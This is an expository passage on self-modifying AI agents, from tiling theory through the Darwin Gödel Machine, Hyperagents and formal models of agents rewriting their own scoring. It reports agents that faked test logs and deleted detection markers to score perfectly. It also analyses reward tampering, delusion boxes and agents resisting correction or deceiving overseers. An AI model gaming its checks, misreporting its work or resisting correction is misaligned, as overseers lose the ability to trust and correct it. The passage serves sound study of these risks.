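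One approach is to limit what the machine may rewrite. If the new version has to submit each proof to a checker that never changes, nobody has to trust its proofs in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency* notes that the problem becomes much harder if the new version may act on its own.

Another approach, called parametric polymorphism, adds a number κ (kappa) to the logic without specifying its value. Each agent may trust its successor's proofs as long as κ is above zero, and the successor reasons with κ − 1. If κ were a specific number, agents could extend this trust through only that many rewrites. Because they never learn anything about κ, they can always build another successor, as a reply in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes the early constructions of this kind as clever but having "a nonstandard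 flavor".

Another approach is to change the logic. Many formal theories of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that every statement is provable, including false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way, and proposes two that avoid the problem.

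Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, model agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. In their model, an agent's policy is a table that gives an action for every observation, and some actions overwrite entries in the table. For example, a robot's policy might be to rewire itself at 9 o'clock so that it will press a green button at 10. To an outside observer, this looks the same as a policy of pretending to rewire itself at 9 and then pressing the green button anyway.

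The first theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may still make changes it considers equally good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every later choice and no version of the agent has to trust another. They prefer what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that a useful theorem must allow for a successor whose actions the present agent cannot predict.

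A second theorem covers agents that choose one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and must choose again. Choosing green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that it chose red first is above two thirds, red has the higher expected payoff the second time. It then has a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses both actions together. The theorem excludes such cases by assumption, and Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

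A more realistic agent cannot finish every calculation it starts, so it is uncertain even about mathematics. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for such agents, based on the theory of logical induction. Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. According to the MATS page *Abram Demski*, Demski now models human intellectual progress and AI progress as separate logical inductors and studies when one should trust the other.

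All of this work is far from any program that runs today. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* pointed out in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic. It is much easier to measure how well a language model's code works than to state axioms from which anyone could prove that it works.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system modifies a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The system can change the agent's code, which contains its instructions to the model, its tools and the order in which it works, but the model's weights stay constant. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

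The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent analyses logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents get further tasks on one of the benchmarks.
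5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The two benchmarks were SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. After 80 cycles, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Much stronger models have since come out, so the scores are now mainly useful for comparing versions of the method.

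A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single piece of text, whereas the first agent had to handle whole files. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran three simplified versions to find out which parts of the method mattered. The Polyglot scores are for the tasks used during the search.

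| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench, the version without self-modification achieved 19 of the 30 points of improvement, so much of the gain came from having a language model suggest changes and keeping the successful ones. Self-modification added the other 11 points. In the full method, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. This suggests that later agents had become better at modifying themselves.

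The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad edit becomes the starting point for all later ones. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, at cycles 4 and 56, so a method that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

The Polyglot scores in the table probably overstate the gain somewhat, because choosing the highest scorer out of about 80 agents favours those that happened to do well on the 50 tasks tested. The best agent's score dropped from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent's hardly changed.

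The improvements carried over to some other models but not all. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, scored only 1.2 points higher than the first agent when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot.

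The archive, the choice of parents, the benchmark and the prompt that asks for a new feature all stay fixed. People wrote that prompt specifically for coding agents. The method also assumes that an agent that does better on coding tasks will be better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying itself is a coding task, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to an agent that writes poetry, for example.

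### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November 2026) removed that assumption by making the procedure that proposes changes editable. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The first meta agent had a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works as before.

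The researchers tested the method on four kinds of task:

- Coding, with the Polyglot benchmark.
- Paper review, where the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- Robot training, where the agent writes a reward function that a simulated four-legged robot then learns from. The agents practised on walking forward, and the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible.
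- Grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which they kept back to test whether improvements carried over to a new subject.

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The next table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 cycles on paper review and robot training together.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
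|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading, because tossing a coin would get about half of the decisions right. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a large part of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. The version with an unchanging meta agent usually failed to fix it in 100 cycles, so it is a weak baseline. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a better comparison. The hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant on either task, but they matched it without anyone having to adapt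 them.

The robot task shows more clearly what the agents learned. A reward function based only on height makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. To score higher, the robot has to jump, so the reward must encourage it to crouch first. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always produced jumping, while those of the hand-adapted system often produced only standing.

The meta agents also wrote tools for their own use, including a record of every generation's scores and a file of notes. In one run, the notes recorded that generation 55 had predicted 63% of the review decisions correctly but was too harsh, and that generation 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of papers and predicting only 52% of the decisions correctly. The next change tightened the criteria for rejection. This feedback is self-referential because the program reads a history of its own versions before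 deciding how to change.

### Does the ability to improve carry over?

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper review and robot runs and gave them the mathematics grading task. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. They also transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately.

| What they transferred | Improvement in each of five runs | Median |
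|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The paper's strongest evidence comes from its transfer test. Every run with a transferred meta agent did far better than any run that transferred neither the meta agent nor the task agent, and the transferred task agents contributed little. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement of zero on the same test.

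It is less clear how general the transferred ability is. Paper review and mathematics grading both require an agent to read a long text and choose one of a few labels, and the first agent again scored zero because of its answer format. A meta agent that had already solved these problems for papers started with a large advantage. The advantage also faded. After 200 cycles with self-modification on, hyperagents that started from transferred agents reached 0.640 and those from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

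The method also improved a good grading program designed by people. Starting from that program and a transferred meta agent, it raised accuracy on the full set of grading tasks from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, which the old one tended to mark as completely right or completely wrong.

### What the hyperagents could not edit

The language model, the tasks, the evaluation and the number of cycles stayed fixed, and so did the formula for choosing parents. That formula gives each agent the weight

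1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the best three agents and n is its number of working children. Suppose the best three agents score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so that m is 0.4. If the first has four children and the third has none, their weights are about 0.15 and 0.27. The third agent is therefore nearly twice as likely to become the next parent.

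In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite this formula, which at first chose purely at random. The agents independently arrived at versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to options that have had few trials. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable formula and 0.532 with the handmade one. None of the differences was statistically significant, and there is no sign that the editable formula worked better than the handmade one.

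Improvement levelled off within a few hundred cycles. The revised paper states that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". It also notes that every real system has a fixed boundary, and that hyperagents move it outward. This agrees with Kampis's argument about interpreters and processor chips, but the most important fixed part here is probably the language model, because it writes every edit and its abilities limit which edits the system can find.

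### Other ways of choosing and timing the changes

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three other systems that make different choices about what to change and when. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program in memory while running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, because an agent with a modest score may still be a good starting point for others. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its tools while working on a software problem, instead of between rounds of testing.

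*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (September 2026), a paper on evolving learned optimisers, groups Gödel Agent with Hyperagents as systems that can edit their own procedure for making changes. It notes that many earlier systems used language models to vary programs but never rewrote the procedure itself.

### AI that helps to build its successors

None of these systems changes the language model's weights. At AI companies, models also help with the research and programming that produce the next model. This is a much larger loop, in which people still make many of the decisions and each round takes months.

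In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which were also the systems being measured.

The 26% share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If that share had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking results, or larger if Claude also sped up the work that people led.

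In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capability rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

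Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are compatible if AI's contribution grew quickly in those weeks, or if it helped keep progress from slowing. A steady index can't rule out the second possibility, because it doesn't show how fast the same researchers would have advanced without AI.

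## What judges the change

The hyperagents could rewrite almost all of their own code, but not the tests that scored it. Most self-modifying controllers similarly keep the evaluator outside the part that changes. The homeostat's builder chose how far a magnet could swing before the switches moved. In animals, Ashby attributed the limits on the essential variables to heredity, so an individual animal cannot decide that a body temperature of 45 °C is acceptable. In a model-reference controller, the designer's model sets the standard.

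The furnace controller that multiplied its limit by four at every reversal was already relaxing its own standard for failure. If it could have raised the limit to a billion degrees in one step, it would never have detected a failure again.

### Fifty, ten or nothing

Suppose an agent has ten steps left, and its task earns 1 point per step. It finds that it could rewrite its scoring code so that the score reads 5 at every step without any work. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three ways an agent might value its future, and each gives a different answer to whether the agent should make this change.

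| Type of agent | Scoring it uses | Rule it expects to follow later | Value of carrying on | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | present or future | 10 | 50 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | present | present | 10 | 10 | either |
| Realistic | present | future | 10 | 0 | declines |

The hedonistic agent counts the points that the new scoring code will award. The realistic agent predicts that it will stop working after the rewrite, and its present scoring code awards no points for that. The ignorant agent also uses its present scoring code, but assumes that the rewrite won't affect its behaviour. It expects to earn 10 points either way, so it might make the change by accident.

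The forecast also matters when someone else changes the scoring. In the discussion of Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, a commenter describes an agent that chooses A or B and then chooses again. Between the two choices, another program will replace the agent's payoffs.

| Choices | Payoff at first | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
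| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent starts with A because it expects to choose A again and earn 10. But its new payoffs will lead it to choose B, and by its original payoffs that outcome is worth −1. A realistic agent foresees this and starts with B, which leads to a second B and a payoff of 1.

### Bargains and delusions

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, proposed the Simpleton Gambit to test whether various kinds of agent would modify themselves to their own detriment. The agent can have the highest possible utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action. Heinisch works out how agents whose scoring can change would respond. An agent that adds up whatever score it will have at each step accepts if the later gain outweighs the immediate loss. An agent that judges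 everything by its final scoring always accepts. The alternative proposed in the comments, an agent that judges by its present scoring, refuses.

An agent can also falsify the information that its rule and scoring code receive, without changing either. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, places a programmable filter called a delusion box between the environment and the agent's senses. It argues that three of four kinds of agent would use the box.

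| What the agent seeks | What it would do with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Set the reward signal to its maximum |
| A goal, judged by what it observes | Produce the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions of its inputs | Make the inputs easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoid constant use, because the box hides the environment |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r its average reward without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), because the agent might earn 1 at every step if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may use it at a lower P. This threshold is about 0.67 when r is 0.5 and 0.91 when r is 0.9.

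Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that has set its reward to the maximum can lose that reward only if something alters its code. In the simplified case they analyse, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only purpose is to survive. It may keep monitoring the real environment for threats, even though its reward no longer depends on anything useful there.

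These agents have unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau describe most of their results as arguments rather than proofs. But they note that a Gödel machine, which reasons carefully about its rewrites, could also use the delusion box to falsify its inputs.

### A proof that the goal survives

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each of their three types of agent. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the rule or scoring function for the next step. The agent cannot choose from every conceivable rule. A rule specifies an action for every history, and each action would include a choice of rule, so the set of all rules would have to be larger than itself. They avoid this contradiction by letting the agent choose only rules that have names, such as computer programs.

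In one example, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug in the interface. The bug lets it replace its scoring function with one that always returns 1. Scores range from 0 to 1, so a hedonistic agent can do no better, and the first theorem shows that making such a change is always optimal for it. The second theorem shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to making the change.

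The third theorem covers the realistic agent. If its first rule is optimal, every later rule that it adopts will act just as well by the original scoring function. The proof goes step by step:

1. The agent's present rule picks the best available action.
2. That action includes the choice of the next rule, and its value depends on what the next rule will do.
3. A next rule that would act badly in some situation that might arise would lower this value, so the action that chose it would not have been the best.
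4. The next rule therefore also picks the best available action, and the argument repeats.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result, but it required that an agent modify itself only when the change was a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are no worse by its original standard.

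The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows how each rewrite would change its behaviour. It also assumes that a rewrite does not itself alter the agent's scores or the environment's responses. Its guarantee covers only the scoring function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened.

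### The deleted markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not edit its benchmarks, but some of them falsified evidence about their own work. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that was supposed to run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. Instead, it wrote a fake log showing that all the tests had passed. The log became part of the text it worked from, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

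The researchers responded by adding a second score, which measured how often an agent invented the output of its tools, and asked the system to improve that score. Many of the changes addressed the problem. In some cases, however, an agent deleted the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented output, although its instructions forbade this. The code then detected no invented output, and one such agent got a perfect score.

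This was closer to using a delusion box than to rewriting a goal, because the scoring function had not changed. The system favours agents that score highly after a change, so if the change can affect the measurement, the system makes the same comparison as the hedonistic agent, 50 against 10. It did not need an agent that preferred a false score to a real one.

Battle's spinning robot and Layzell's accidental radio also satisfied a measure without doing the task, but neither changed the measure, so a better measure would have fixed those cases. The deleted markers show that a designer also has to protect the measuring equipment, for instance by having the surrounding system, rather than the agent's own code, record which tools have run.

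The researchers noticed the missing markers because the system records every change and the agent that made it. They also ran the agents in isolated environments, under human supervision and with limited access to the web. Sakana AI says more work is needed to stop a model from attempting this kind of cheating.

### An error too small to notice

An agent that judges by its current scoring may still make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines a realistic agent whose choices come within some small amount ε of the best possible value. Like many AI systems, the agent discounts the future, multiplying the value of each point by γ for every step of delay.

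Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent can earn 1 point per step forever. Its future is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. Suppose also that a rewrite would make it stop working for good at step 67. The loss is 10 points when valued at step 67, but only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, when valued at step 1. An agent with an ε of 0.01 might therefore accept the rewrite.

In general, the agent's expected loss at step t, as valued at that step, can be as large as the smaller of

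ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The first expression grows tenfold about every 22 steps with γ = 0.9, and about every 230 steps with γ = 0.99. It grows because discounting makes distant damage look negligible in advance. This does not require one mistake to cause another. If an agent could not change its rule, and that rule always stayed within 0.01 of the best, the agent would never lose more than 0.01.

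Wrong knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If an agent reasons perfectly but its scoring function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 of the 10 points, however long it runs. If its predictions are off by up to 0.01 in probability, it loses at most about 1.65 points. These losses don't grow, because the agent judges every rewrite by the same nearly correct knowledge and never accepts one that looks worse. An agent that reasons perfectly but discounts too heavily doesn't deteriorate either.

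Tětek and colleagues calculate only the worst case and do not predict that every such agent will decline. Their agent can make any change at any time, and nobody corrects it. They suggest studying errors that vary randomly and agents that know how unreliable their own reasoning is. Their result shows that Everitt and colleagues' guarantee can fail completely for an almost perfect agent.

### Rules that fit any evidence

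A change can also pass a fair test by luck. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that judge changes using limited data. It describes a tension between utility and learning, in which a change that raises the agent's score now can make its future scores worthless as evidence.

One example is an agent that classifies points on a line as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can change sign only once, but one of degree 9 can change sign nine times, which is enough to fit any labels on ten points, even random ones. If the agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, it will eventually classify all ten points correctly, but it will have no reason to expect that it can classify a new point correctly.

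The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a family of rules can assign every possible combination of labels. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because an agent that considers only one rule at a time might still be able to fit anything if it can keep replacing that rule.

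They propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests:

1. The new rule must belong to a family that the designer has chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.
2. The error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for chance and τ is a safety margin.

Here ε is roughly √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. Unless the allowance is too small, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

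The first part of the second test is very hard to pass. With K = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the measured error has to fall by about 7 percentage points, not counting the margin. With 60 examples, the number of tasks many of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents attempted, the same formula requires a fall of 93 points. No agent in those experiments improved by nearly that much in one change, so a system that followed this rule would have made no progress.

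These requirements are strict because the guarantee must hold for any source of data, however unfavourable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often perform far better on new data than such bounds suggest. Their proof that an agent will drift beyond every limit also assumes that its utility directly rewards greater flexibility. An agent that modifies itself without limit therefore loses the guarantee, but it may still learn well.

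The two tests protect learning only if the agent cannot weaken them. Wang and colleagues write that "the guardian must also be guarded", either by making the tests impossible to change, by enforcing them from outside, or by requiring every change to them to pass a similar test. They do not claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each safeguard needs another to protect it.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this work to the correction of AI agents. Human feedback and other safety training teach an agent from a limited number of examples. If an agent's changes to itself leave it unable to generalise from those examples, more feedback of the same kind may have little effect, which would be a serious problem for a designer who planned to fix mistakes after they appeared. However, the argument relies on the same theorem about flexibility,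 so it shows that correction is not guaranteed to work in general, not that it will fail.

### When the evaluator is wrong

All these ways of protecting an evaluator assume it is worth protecting. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for sorting parcels by size. After four of its ten steps, the designers realise they need the parcels sorted by destination and try to change the scoring. Judged by the current scoring, the agent will earn 6 more points if it prevents the change and none if it allows the change. The calculation that led the realistic agent to refuse a false score now gives it a reason to resist its designers.

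Everitt and colleagues recognise this problem and two related ones. If an agent's scoring function changes as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, because satisfying a later function earns no points under its present one. It may also remove its routine for trying new actions, since experiments usually lower the expected score. It could then keep a wrong model of the world indefinitely, like a cautious controller that has stopped probing.

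One solution is a fixed scoring function that allows for correction. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that changes to an agent's utility function may be part of the agent's definition, rather than actions it chooses for its own benefit. The parcel agent could earn 1 point for every step in which it sorts parcels according to the designers' latest instructions. When they switch from size to destination, it can still earn 6 points by complying. A larger constant function then covers both the old standard and the new one, as in the argument about machines that change their own rules.

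This gives the agent a reason to influence the instructions. If it often makes mistakes when sorting by destination, it could get more reward by persuading the designers to ask for something easier. Heinisch describes the same problem with an agent that is rewarded whenever a man called Bob presses a button. The agent might help Bob, but it might also threaten him, deceive him or find someone else to press the button.

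The designer of a simple controller can change its evaluator from outside. An engineer can replace a furnace's reference model without resistance because the controller cannot predict or prevent the replacement. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper likewise describes adding a new score after the old ones failed to penalise invented test results. But people can correct an evaluator this way only if they discover that it is wrong, and an agent that can falsify its test results can also hide the evidence they would need.
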